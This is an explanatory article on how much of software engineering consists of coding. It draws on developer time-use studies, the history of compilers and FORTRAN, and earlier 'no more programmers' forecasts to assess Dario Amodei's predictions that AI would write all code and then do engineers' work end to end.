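# Automating software engineering: what "coding" covers, and how the forecast that AI would write all code within a year has fared

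## What does software engineering include besides writing code?

Software engineering is the work of producing software and keeping it running, from deciding what a program should do to repairing it years after its release. Writing code, the instructions a computer carries out, is one part of that work. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have written a growing share of code since the early 2020s, and they now also run, test and correct it.

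In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. In January 2026 he predicted that within six to twelve months, models might do most or all of what software engineers do "end to end". That means taking work from a stated goal to working, accepted software without a person doing any step, though speakers differ on which steps count. How much further the second prediction goes than the first depends on how much of software engineering involves work other than writing code.

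Ian Sommerville's classic textbook definition of software engineering covers every aspect of producing software: requirements, design, validation, later change, and the human processes that connect them (summarised in Alenezi, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*).

### One feature, from request to repair

To see what those words mean in practice, suppose a company sells a web program for sending invoices, and its customers ask for a button that exports their invoices to a spreadsheet.

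Before anyone writes code, somebody has to decide what the button should do, such as which columns go into the file, whether cancelled invoices appear in it, and whether every employee of a customer may export all the invoices or only an administrator. Engineers call these decisions *requirements*. Some come from customers and some from the company's lawyers or security staff, and a product manager has to choose between them when they conflict.

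The next step is *design*. The program could build the file while the customer waits, which is simple but fails for a customer with 400,000 invoices. Or it could build the file in the background and email a link, which means storing the file, making the link expire and checking who opens it. The second design involves parts of the program that other teams maintain, so somebody has to talk to those teams.

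Then a developer writes the code, perhaps a hundred lines, along with some automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. She saves her work in *commits*, which are recorded sets of changes to the code that her colleagues can later look at or undo. When the button works on her own machine, she opens a *pull request*, which submits her changes for review before they join the project's main version. A server runs all the program's tests. A colleague reads the changes and asks why the dates in the file are in the server's time zone and not the customer's. She corrects the dates, the colleague approves, and she *merges* the pull request, adding her changes to the main version.

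Customers don't get the button until the company issues a *release*, a packaged version of the program made available to users, often to a few of them first. Once the button is in operation, somebody watches for errors and answers complaints. On the third day, a customer called "Smith, Jones Ltd" reports that every column in the spreadsheet has slipped one place to the right. The developer reproduces the fault and traces it to a line of code that treats the comma in the name as the start of a new column. She writes a test for that case, fixes the line and opens another pull request. Two years later, the outside code library that produces the spreadsheet files stops receiving security updates, and somebody has to replace it. Such work is called *maintenance*, and for a successful program it goes on much longer than the original development.

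Requirements, design, coding, testing, review, release, operation and maintenance make up the software development lifecycle. Real projects constantly return to earlier stages, as in the comma example. Merging comes in the middle of the cycle, well after the request and well before the work reaches users, which limits what counting merged code can show. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity, therefore uses two measures of time. One runs from the opening of a pull request to its merge. The other, "Idea-to-Customer", runs from the first planning to when customers receive the work, so it includes the time before the first commit and after the last merge.

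### Autocomplete, agents beside the developer, agents left alone

AI tools enter this cycle in different ways. The oldest of the current kinds is *autocomplete*, which suggests code while a person types. When the developer of the export button types the name of a function, the tool proposes the next line or the next ten, and she presses tab to accept them or keeps typing. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, describe how GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, quickly suggests code at the cursor based on the code nearby. Copilot also has a chat window, where a developer can ask about one or more whole files and get explanations as well as code. In both cases, the developer decides piece by piece what goes into the program.

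A *coding agent* reads, writes, runs and tests code by itself. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) define it as a large language model combined with a "harness", the surrounding software that lets the model open files, run commands and see the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The three researchers date the agents' move into the mainstream to the introduction of Claude Code in February 2025, and they say that a jump in the models' reliability in November 2025 made agents considerably easier to adopt.

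Many developers supervise an agent as it works. The developer describes the export button, watches the agent search the code and draft a plan, stops it when it picks the wrong design, and reads the result. She can also leave the agent to work unattended on its own copy of the code and submit a finished pull request later. The same product can often be used both ways, and the difference is how long a person leaves it alone.

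That length varies widely. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on business products in live use usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes when working on prototypes. In *AutoRAGBench* (November 2026), a test in which agents had to build programs that look up documents to answer questions, the agents built, tested and revised their systems over several hours.

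### Narrow coding, broad coding and a finer map

"Coding" has two senses, and much of the disagreement about AI and programmers comes from switching between them. In the *narrow sense*, coding is turning a decision about what a program should do into text in a programming language. In the *broad sense*, it also includes testing, debugging and restructuring the code at hand. For the export button, narrow coding is writing the hundred lines, and broad coding also includes testing them and tracking down the comma. Neither sense covers deciding what to do about cancelled invoices, talking with the other teams, the colleague's review, the release, or the monitoring afterwards. Autocomplete helps mostly with narrow coding. An agent that runs its own tests and fixes its own mistakes does broad coding, and sometimes more.

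Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, divide the field more finely, because they think research has paid too much attention to generating code and too little to everything else. Their taxonomy has six families of task:

- code generation, from a half-written snippet or from a description in ordinary language;
- code transformation, which takes in restructuring working code without changing what it does (*refactoring*), moving it to another language or version, and making it faster;
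- testing and program analysis, including the repair of faults;
- maintenance, under which they put documentation, the review of pull requests and answering questions about existing code;
- scaffolding and meta-code, the set-up and supporting files around a program;
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification demands.

Gu and colleagues add three measures because tasks in the same family can differ in how hard they are to automate. *Scope* is the extent of the change: a single function, a self-contained unit such as a file, or a whole project. *Logical complexity* is how much reasoning the task needs. It is low for a program that stores and retrieves records, medium for most programming-interview puzzles, and high for breaking a cipher or writing a large program whose parts run at the same time without corrupting each other's data.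 *Level of human intervention* is how much a person is involved. At low autonomy, the person controls the task and gives the AI small pieces. At medium autonomy, the two coordinate goals and tasks. At high autonomy, the AI drives the work and turns to the person only when it needs to or for a final check.

A task can score high on one measure and low on another. Refactoring often needs little complex reasoning, but a small change can spread through an entire codebase. It is also hard to automate fully because developers disagree about how tidy code needs to be. One rule of thumb is to wait until the same code has appeared three times before refactoring it. Moving old banking programs out of COBOL, a language from around 1960, scores high on both scope and logical complexity, so many companies have put it off. Gu and colleagues doubt that fully autonomous optimisation is desirable in many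 cases, since the right trade-off between speed and readability can depend on facts outside the code, such as the hardware. Many popular coding tests for AI consist of function-sized puzzles of medium to high logical complexity, so a high score on them covers only a small part of software engineering.

Gu and colleagues think a system must do well on all three measures to count as an AI software engineer. Every family in the taxonomy starts from code or a specification that someone has already supplied, and none covers gathering requirements. Gu and colleagues hope for a future in which people still make the "critical decisions of what to build". A system could fulfil that hope and still not be "end to end" as some people use the phrase.

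### How developers spend their time

Researchers have mostly relied on developers' own estimates of how much time they spend coding, which range from about a tenth of the working week to well over half.

*Time Warp*, a survey at Microsoft by Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), is near the low end. They first interviewed 12 developers to list 16 activities. In June and July 2024 they invited 6,000 randomly selected developers in India and the United States to report the hours they had spent on each activity over the last five working days, and 484 completed the survey. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding about 11%, debugging about 9%, designing systems about 6% and reviewing colleagues' code about 5%. Respondents said coding would take about 20% of their ideal week.

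These figures need caution because only 8% of those invited completed the survey, all of them worked for one company, and they estimated their own hours. Microsoft was also in the middle of a security push that summer, which may have reduced the time spent on ordinary work, though Kumar and colleagues spread the invitations over a month to lessen the effect. The list of activities matters at least as much as the sample. It separated "coding new features" from refactoring, debugging and writing tests, so the 11% measures coding in the narrow sense, and probably not all of that, since lines written to fix a fault would count as debugging.

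Later figures from Microsoft are a little higher. DX's *The SPACE of AI*, a newsletter's summary of a paper by Microsoft researchers, puts the writing of new features at 14% of developers' time. Houck and colleagues give about 15% of the day for writing new code, and 25–30% including testing and debugging. Microsoft's public page about the framework applies the same percentages to developers across the industry and says the rest of their time goes to operational work, software updates, meetings, compliance, administration, and writing and reviewing design documents. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Houck and colleagues quote earlier research instead of making a new count, and Houck also co-wrote *Time Warp*. Houck and colleagues cite the figures to warn managers against expecting a whole company to speed up as much as a single coding task does.

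A field study at the German software company SAP points to a much larger share. Before following 22 developers at two sites in California for four days each, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked them how many hours each common task took in a regular week. Among the 21 who gave usable answers, writing code took an average of 29% of the time, meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. Counting debugging and running tests as coding raises its share to about 53%, nearly double the figure for writing code alone. A sample of 21 volunteers, all of whom had to know Java, is not enough to overturn the survey of 484 people, but that survey is not solid enough to justify dismissing the SAP results.

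Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, compared several such studies and concluded that the differences come mainly from the design of the instrument. Surveys with a detailed list of activities put active coding at 11–16%. The 16% is the figure for application development in a 2024 survey by the market researcher IDC, which offered developers eight broad activities. Bakal counts the same percentage from the software company Atlassian as independent confirmation, which is doubtful because the two may well be the same figure. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* mentions the 16% in passing, while recalling an argument from the year before, and does not present it as a result of the company's new survey.

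A survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, is at the other extreme. According to Bakal, 46% of its respondents spend more than 60% of their working time on coding, which includes related activities such as debugging and refactoring. The 60% figure is not an average, though people sometimes misquote the result as "developers spend 60% of their time coding". JetBrains surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 and, according to its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), balanced the answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products. The company acknowledges in the report that users of those products may have been more likely to respond.

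Observing developers doesn't settle how much time they spend coding, because much of their work is understanding programs, which may or may not count as coding. Xia and colleagues, cited by Bakal, observed 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of that time understanding programs. Minelli and colleagues recorded 18 developers' activity in the software they use to write code, and only about 5% of it was editing. A developer who reads code for an hour and then spends a minute or two changing three lines would probably say in a survey that she had been coding for an hour, though only the editing is coding in the strict, narrow sense.

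Most of these figures come from before agents were common. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) analyses an August 2026 survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, where Kumar and colleagues ran their 2024 survey. In the newer survey, 89% said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit" in their daily work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed the same developers over two rounds of questions. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without an assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Their average answers for designing and debugging were close to "about the same". Between the rounds, 40% changed their answer on reviewing code towards more time.

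Screen recordings support those impressions. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers at the evaluation group METR labelled recordings of developers working on 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller proportion of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. None of the sixteen activities on the 2024 Microsoft list describes that kind of supervision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use agents, 83% said the agents reduced their workload, but 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

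Agents do not spend most of their time on narrow coding either. In *AutoRAGBench*, three of the OpenAI models tested spent under 10% of their working time on coding and 60–77% on testing, although the testing time includes waiting for test jobs to finish. Coding's share was higher, at 22–33%, when measured by the amount of text the models produced.

### Brooks and the difficulty that tools do not remove

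In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 in the 1960s, offered a rule of thumb for scheduling software projects. He allotted a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing the components and a quarter to testing the whole system. A sixth is about 17%, which is close to the modern survey figures, but the match is partly a coincidence because Brooks was dividing a project's schedule, while the surveys divide a person's week, including meetings. Like the survey figures, his also depends on what counts as coding. If testing is included, the share rises from a sixth to two thirds.

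His more influential argument, in the essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986), distinguished two kinds of difficulty. *Accidental* difficulty comes from the means of producing software, such as awkward programming languages, slow machines and the labour of getting an idea into a form that a computer accepts. *Essential* difficulty lies in the idea itself, in working out precisely what the software should do in every case and how its parts fit together. The misplaced comma in the export button is at least mostly accidental. Deciding whether a cancelled invoice belongs in the export is an essential difficulty, which no programming language makes easier.

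Brooks thought that earlier inventions, especially high-level languages, had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. He calculated that removing all the remaining accidental work could not make developers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine tenths of all effort. He did not believe the share was nearly that high, so he expected no single technique to deliver a tenfold gain within a decade.

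In a related argument, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the real product of a software project is the understanding of the problem and the program shared by the people who built it, and that this understanding decays when they leave. Alenezi concludes from these arguments that automating code production does not by itself automate software engineering.

An obvious objection is that Brooks was writing about tools that help people express a design they have already worked out, whereas agents can do some of the working out. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had agents draft and check requirements documents, build whole features, debug, and search logs. One used an agent to catch up on code changes made during his paternity leave, so the agent supplied a small part of the understanding that Naur thought existed only in people's heads. If an agent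 can list the awkward cases for the export button, propose an answer to each and build two versions to compare, it is working on the essential difficulty, and Brooks's calculation no longer limits how much the tools can help.

The strength of this reply depends on whether "design" means doing the design work or having authority over it. Ververs and colleagues studied the published accounts of four prominent developers who were early adopters of agents in 2025. All four let agents brainstorm alternatives or draft specifications, but made the architectural decisions themselves. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed a wider group in 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable. Four hand-picked writers and an exploratory survey cannot show how common this is. The fact that developers kept these decisions also doesn't prove that agents would make them badly.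 It may only reflect what developers were willing to hand over, which was already changing between 2025 and 2026.

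## Was coding automated before language models?

Coding, as the word was used around 1950, was automated before language models. It meant writing out a particular machine's instructions one by one, and over the following decades programs called *compilers* took over nearly all of that work. People kept the word and applied it to writing in a programming language, which is the narrow sense of coding today.

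### Coding before programming languages

In *Planning and Coding of Problems for an Electronic Computing Instrument* (1948), Goldstine and von Neumann work through examples for a computer then under construction in Princeton. Problem 10 is to find the area under a curve, given its height at evenly spaced points. They first choose Simpson's rule, a formula that adds up the heights with different weights, and rewrite it as a running sum so that the machine can repeat one short step for each point. They then draw a flow diagram of eleven boxes, write the machine's instructions ("orders") for each box, and finally replace their own labels with the numbers of actual memory positions. The finished program has 35 orders.

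Early writers differed on which of these steps counted as coding. *The Myth of the Coder*, a historical article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, points out that Goldstine and von Neumann excluded only the mathematics and treated the flow diagram as part of "the coding proper". Six years after Goldstine and von Neumann, Jones (1954), in an MIT master's thesis titled *A Survey of Automatic Coding Techniques for Digital Computers*, used "programming" for analysing a problem and charting its flow, and "coding" for spelling out every operation in symbols the machine could use.

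Jones thought coding in this sense was boring, laborious and mostly clerical, and ideally wanted to be rid of it altogether. The coder had to remember where every number and instruction was stored in memory, and might think of 36 and write 63. If she inserted an instruction she had forgotten, everything after it moved, and she had to correct every reference to the positions that had changed. If the machine mistook a number for an instruction, it could do almost anything, and often repeated the same steps until somebody stopped it by hand.

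*The Myth of the Coder* finds little evidence of the class of lowly "coders" who, as histories of computing often describe it, did this work for the programmers above them. At an MIT summer conference in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups distinguished the two jobs. Much of the talk about coders in the trade magazines of the time came from Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department for the UNIVAC computer, and her team. In 1954 Hopper called the coder's function "the first human operation to be replaced by the computer itself". She was promoting the software that would replace it, and her case was easier to make if the coder was a separate, error-prone worker. In most places, the computer took over coding from programmers, who still had the rest of their job to do.

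### The compiler as automatic coder

Hopper's A-2 compiler, in use from November 1953, built programs from a library of pieces of machine code on magnetic tape. The programmer wrote a short line of what Jones called "pseudo-code", naming an operation and the memory positions involved. The compiler found the matching piece in the library, copied it into the new program and adjusted its addresses.

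Many programmers doubted, with some reason, that a machine could code well enough to compete with them. John Backus, who led IBM's work on the FORTRAN language, recalled that the early "automatic programming" systems he knew had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, at a time when an hour on a large machine cost several hundred dollars. FORTRAN's designers therefore aimed to produce machine code as good as a person's. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports that the project took two and a half years and about 18 person-years of work, and that IBM released the result to all users of its 704 computer in April 1957.

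The contrast with hand coding is easiest to see in a single step. At one point in Problem 10, the machine adds a newly computed term to the running sum. Goldstine and von Neumann needed three orders for that, and a FORTRAN programmer needs one formula, here with names chosen to match:

| FORTRAN | Orders in the 1948 program | What each order does |
|---|---|---|
| `SUM = SUM + TERM` | `27` | fetches the running sum from memory position 27 |
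| | `28 h` | adds the number in position 28 |
| | `27 S` | stores the result back in position 27 |

The two belong to different machines, so this is not the output of a real compiler, but the division of labour is the same. The FORTRAN programmer doesn't choose positions 27 and 28 and never needs to know them. Longer formulas save more. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give a one-line program for a root of a quadratic equation:

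`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `SQRTF` takes a square root and `**2` squares a number. The compiler determined the order of the operations, calculated `B/2.0` only once although it appeared twice, and squared the number by ordinary multiplication because that was faster.

Backus and his colleagues expected FORTRAN to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been, and they reported that it had. In one case, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the 704 translated them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong answers, which he traced to an error in one of his statements and corrected. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. By that estimate, assuming eight-hour days, FORTRAN made the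 coding six times faster. Across a range of early programs, from helicopter design to weather prediction, Backus and his colleagues estimated that it cut coding time by a factor of 4 to 20. They conceded that such ratios were hard to estimate and that a single case chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

Even at the low end, a saving of that size mattered more in 1957 than it would now. Planning, writing and debugging a program usually took more than 90% of the time needed to solve a problem by computer, and the general plan was often a small job compared with the machine-level detail. FORTRAN therefore removed most of the work in what was then a very large part of the job, whereas writing new code took up a much smaller share of developers' time in the recent surveys. Much of the work FORTRAN removed was accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense.

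The title of the 1957 paper calls FORTRAN an automatic *coding* system, and the project's aim was for the 704 "to code problems for itself". By that usage, a person typing FORTRAN statements was no longer coding, though people today would say she was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that compilers already write all the lines is correct in the older sense of "coding". A forecast that AI will write all the code makes sense only in the newer sense.

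### Sixty years of forecasts, and the number of programmers

Forecasts that programmers would disappear began almost as soon as compilers worked. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations that machines would be technically capable of performing every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years". Around the same time, he wrote that the programming occupation was far more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves.

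The forecast gave 1985 as the latest date by which machines would have this capability, and it failed. It also covered only capability. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, cites Simon's warning that what computers can do "says nothing of how we shall use them". Simon thought economics would settle the division of labour. If computers were a thousand times faster than people at bookkeeping but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation, he expected the share of bookkeepers to fall and the share of stenographers to rise, although the machines were better at both. By that reasoning, there could still be many human programmers even if machines were able to program.

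Others hoped for languages that anyone could read. The designers of COBOL, a business language of 1959–60, wanted it to use as much English as possible and to suit inexperienced programmers. Such languages appealed to managers because they might understand the programs themselves and hire cheaper people to write them (book review, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2013), but managers mostly went on hiring programmers.

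The next wave was *fourth-generation languages*, in which the user describes the report or screen they want and the system works out the steps. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog essay by a computer science teacher, traces the formal use of the term to James Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981). Despite his title, Martin argued that programmers were scarce, and that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that users would have to build many applications themselves. In the same year, a British company sold a program that turned menu choices into BASIC code. It was called The Last One because it was supposed to be the last program a human would need to write.

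In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* called programming "a profession with no future". The specialist it quoted said that fourth-generation languages and application generators halved a project's development time and required much less professional knowledge. He also cited American studies that found fewer students were choosing computer science, which he blamed on shrinking demand for graduates. Much of this technology survived, including database query languages, report builders and spreadsheets. People who did not think of themselves as programmers used these tools for work that had once required a programmer.

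Meanwhile the number of programmers rose. *Software as Labor Process*, by Ensmenger and Aspray, reports that speakers at a 1954 conference on training estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 jobs were available in computing. A widely quoted study of 1967, ten years after FORTRAN, counted 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Some New York firms were so short of staff that they gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. This history shows that a large cut in the labour of coding can accompany a large rise in the number of people who program, because cheaper programs led customers to ask for more of them and for more ambitious ones. It doesn't prove that compilers created the jobs, since computers were also becoming cheaper and far more numerous.

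Later figures are more mixed. US statistics separate the "computer programmer", who writes code to somebody else's design, from the "software developer", who also analyses needs and designs the program. In 2000 there were about 700,000 of each. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* concludes that each wave of tools automated the narrower job but not the broader one. The figures fit that conclusion, though the fall in programmers may partly reflect employers giving the same people a new title. The conclusion also means that the forecasters were partly right about one occupation, roughly the one Hopper described in 1954.

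### Parnas's argument and its limits

Simon had expected machines to be capable of every job in an organisation by 1985. That year, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He explained why in a set of short essays, "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems". One addressed the hope that "automatic programming" would produce the enormous program the shield required. Parnas answered that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one programmers then had. In the 1940s it meant a program that turned short letter codes into holes in a paper tape, and later it meant FORTRAN. Each time, a person still had to state exactly what the computer should do. Once the new language became ordinary, people called writing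 in it "programming" and used "automatic" for whatever came next.

The argument can easily be extended to AI by treating English as the next higher-level language and a prompt as a program written in it. Jones wanted pseudo-code to resemble the everyday working symbols of the person with the problem, and a request in plain English fully meets that aim. *The Myth of the Coder* likewise connects Hopper's promotion of automatic coding to the promises made for ChatGPT, and predicts that programmers will use the new tools to help with existing tasks, as they did with earlier ones.

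Compilers and language models both fill in details that the programmer did not write. A compiler does this by applying fixed rules to a complete specification, while a language model fills in what an incomplete request leaves open. Backus and colleagues found that many of the machine instructions their compiler produced did not correspond to any particular FORTRAN statement. To decide how to use the 704's three index registers, the small stores that kept track of positions in a list, the compiler simulated the program's flow with random numbers to find out which parts would run most often.

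But those choices affected how fast the program ran and were not meant to change its answers, whereas a model's choices can change what the program does. If the request for the invoice-export button doesn't mention cancelled invoices, a coding agent may ask about them, but it may also include them or leave them out without asking, and the program can run either way. The FORTRAN compiler had no such freedom. When a statement broke the rules of the language, the compiler returned it with a remark on the type of error. Making a model perfectly repeatable would not remove this difference, because the model would still be guessing about cancelled invoices, even if it guessed the same way every time.

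Parnas allowed for something like this. He did not expect a drastic improvement unless the systems could start from specifications that described the desired result but not the steps, and he warned that people make mistakes in writing those too. A prompt is often that kind of specification, though much looser than he had in mind. His defenders can answer that a customer who cares about cancelled invoices has to say so, and that a customer who cares about every such case ends up writing a document as exact as a program. For requests that exact, his description still holds, and the model works much like a compiler.

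The comparison with a compiler fits shorter requests badly, because developers seem to treat an agent more like a colleague who has been told roughly what to do. A FORTRAN user kept the FORTRAN statements, corrected mistakes there, and could throw away the machine code and generate it again. Developers who use agents generally keep the generated code, review it and build on it, and many discard the prompt.

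This weakens the lesson people often draw from the failed forecasts. Every tool from A-2 to the fourth-generation languages left a person to analyze the problem, which is partly why programmers had plenty of work. Jones thought a person had to do the analysis because it required reason, which he called exclusively human "at the moment at least".

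## Who predicted what, and by when?

Amodei, too, left the analysis to people in his first forecast, made at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. The event took place on 11 March 2025, according to The Singju Post (2025), a transcript website. The Council's president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave them all on the sofa, living on state payments.

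Amodei answered with the example of coding, where he thought AI was making the most progress. According to the official transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that twelve months on, the world "may" be one in which AI writes "essentially all" of it. Counting from the day of the talk, he expected AI to reach 90% between 11 June and 11 September 2025, and thought it might be writing essentially all code by 11 March 2026.

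People who repeat the forecast often drop the word "may". Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code but called the rest only a possibility. That claim is hard to refute, because the possibility could have been real in March 2025 even if nothing came of it. Two days after the talk, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that those leaders disagreed about timing and impact. A photo caption in the same article omitted the "may" and had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code by that time the next year.

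In the second missing part, straight after the twelve-month clause, Amodei said the programmer would still have to specify the conditions the program must meet and the app's overall purpose and design. She would also have to work out how the new code should fit with existing code, and judge whether a design was secure. For the export button, that covers the cancelled invoices, the talks with other teams and decisions about who may download what. So the forecast was about coding, probably in the narrow sense, because he mentioned neither testing nor debugging. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they supplied these "small pieces". He also expected AI to take over the small pieces eventually, but gave no date.

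Amodei did not say whose code he meant, either. He introduced the forecast with "What we are finding", which could mean that he was speaking from Anthropic's own experience, but "the code" without any limit sounds like everyone's. He also gave no probability. The "70 or 80 percent" confidence he mentioned a few minutes earlier was for a much broader forecast, that within two to four years models would match Nobel laureates in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later estimated a probability for the code forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He assumed that Amodei saw a 50% chance of it coming true by the middle of the forecast's range, four and a half months, and inferred a chance of about 65% within six months.

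### From "the code" to "many teams"

When the six months ended in September 2025, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic". He added that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly." Redwood Research quotes all of these remarks, and Greenblatt disputed that the forecast had come true even at Anthropic.

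Amodei returned to the forecast in February 2026, in an interview with Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he had predicted that AI would write 90% of the *lines* of code, a unit he had not mentioned in March 2025, and that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Each restatement after March 2025 was therefore narrower than what a listener at the Council could reasonably have understood the original forecast to mean.

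### Davos and after

The forecast about software engineering came on 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked Amodei whether he still expected a model by 2026 or 2027 that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate. That timeline was Anthropic's official position as well as his own. Redwood Research notes that the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

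Amodei thought the date would not be far off, because models good at coding and AI research would help build the next models faster. He then said, according to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model "doing most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That range runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027.

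The sentence contains three hedges, "I don't know", "might" and "maybe". It is also vague about what would count. "Most" could be 51%, and "doing" literally describes what models do in practice, but many people took it to mean what models would be *able* to do, which could come much sooner. The headlines *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (IBTimes UK) both turned a remark about work into one about jobs. Both articles also quoted Amodei's description of Anthropic engineers who let the model write the code and then edit it, but ended the quotation before his next words, "I do the things around it".

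A few weeks later he gave Patel a later date for what sounds like a smaller achievement. He was sure that AI would manage "end-to-end coding" within ten years and thought it would take "one or two", which means February 2027 to February 2028. That range starts about when the one he gave at Davos ends. He may have become more cautious, or he may have had a different achievement in mind, since he was talking about AI at the level of a "country of geniuses" on any task whose results a computer can check. In the same conversation he said, "We're already almost there for software engineering." The two dates look like rough statements of the same expectation, that the change would come around 2027, rather than a change of mind.

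Amodei's best-known remark about the order in which AI will take over software work gives no dates. On a podcast that NDTV reported on 24 February 2026, Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, asked him to separate coding from engineering. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei first says that "coding is going away first", then corrects himself to say that AI models are *doing* the coding first. "The broader task of software engineering will take longer", he says, but he expects AI to do that end to end as well. He said people might still handle design, know what users want and manage teams of AI models. He argued that a person who does only 5% of a task, while AI does the rest, becomes 20 times more productive. This is correct only if the AI's 95% takes none of the person's time, including time to check it.

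The remark circulated again in July 2026, when Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper in India, ran it as a headline. The wording matches the February podcast, so it was probably not a new forecast.

On another podcast that February, Amodei compared programmers with chess players. Fifteen or twenty years ago, a person checking a chess program's moves could beat a person or a program playing alone, but programs now play better without the person. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he thought software engineering was now in the phase where a person and a program do better together, and that this phase might be "very brief". This fits poorly with what he told Kamath, because programmers would not become 20 times more productive if their checking added nothing.

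### The five thresholds

Amodei complained to Patel that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions, and set out a five-step scale to separate them. Suppose the company with the export button has ten engineers, who together add 20,000 lines of code and finish 100 tasks in a month.

1. *AI writes 90% of the lines.* Models write 18,000 of the month's lines and the engineers type the other 2,000. All ten still decide what the program should do, instruct the agents and read the results. If writing new code used to take 15% of their week, as in the Microsoft figures, AI has freed at most 13.5% of it, less the time spent on instructing and reading.

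2. *AI writes 100% of the lines.* Nobody types any code, even to fix the misplaced comma. Amodei sees "a big difference in productivity" between this step and the first. He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that whoever writes the last tenth has to know the rest well enough to write it, and the agents have to wait for her.

3. *AI does 90% of the end-to-end tasks.* The scale now counts tasks instead of lines. Agents take 90 of the month's 100 tasks from request to finished work, including jobs such as setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. The ten tasks left to the engineers may well be the hardest, and could easily take up a third of the time that all 100 used to take.

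4. *AI does 100% of today's tasks.* Agents can do everything that the ten engineers do now. The engineers may still have jobs, because Amodei expects "new higher-level things" for them to do, such as managing the agents. The word "today's" matters here, since it fixes the list and leaves out any work that people invent later.

5. *Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.* If the company follows the wider market, it employs one engineer where it used to employ ten. Amodei thinks this will happen but has not said when.

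His March 2025 forecast concerned the first two steps. "Most, maybe all" at Davos could mean anything from somewhat below the third step to the fourth. The fifth step depends on both what AI can do and how much software people want. After FORTRAN, programming became cheaper and the number of programmers grew greatly.

The March 2025 transcript supports Amodei on the main point. He said then that programmers would still have work to do, so those who heard a forecast of 90% fewer engineers had misheard him. It would still be fair to suspect his scale, because he produced it eleven months after the forecast it explains. He also told Patel that he had described a similar progression, for farming, in an essay from the previous month, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026).

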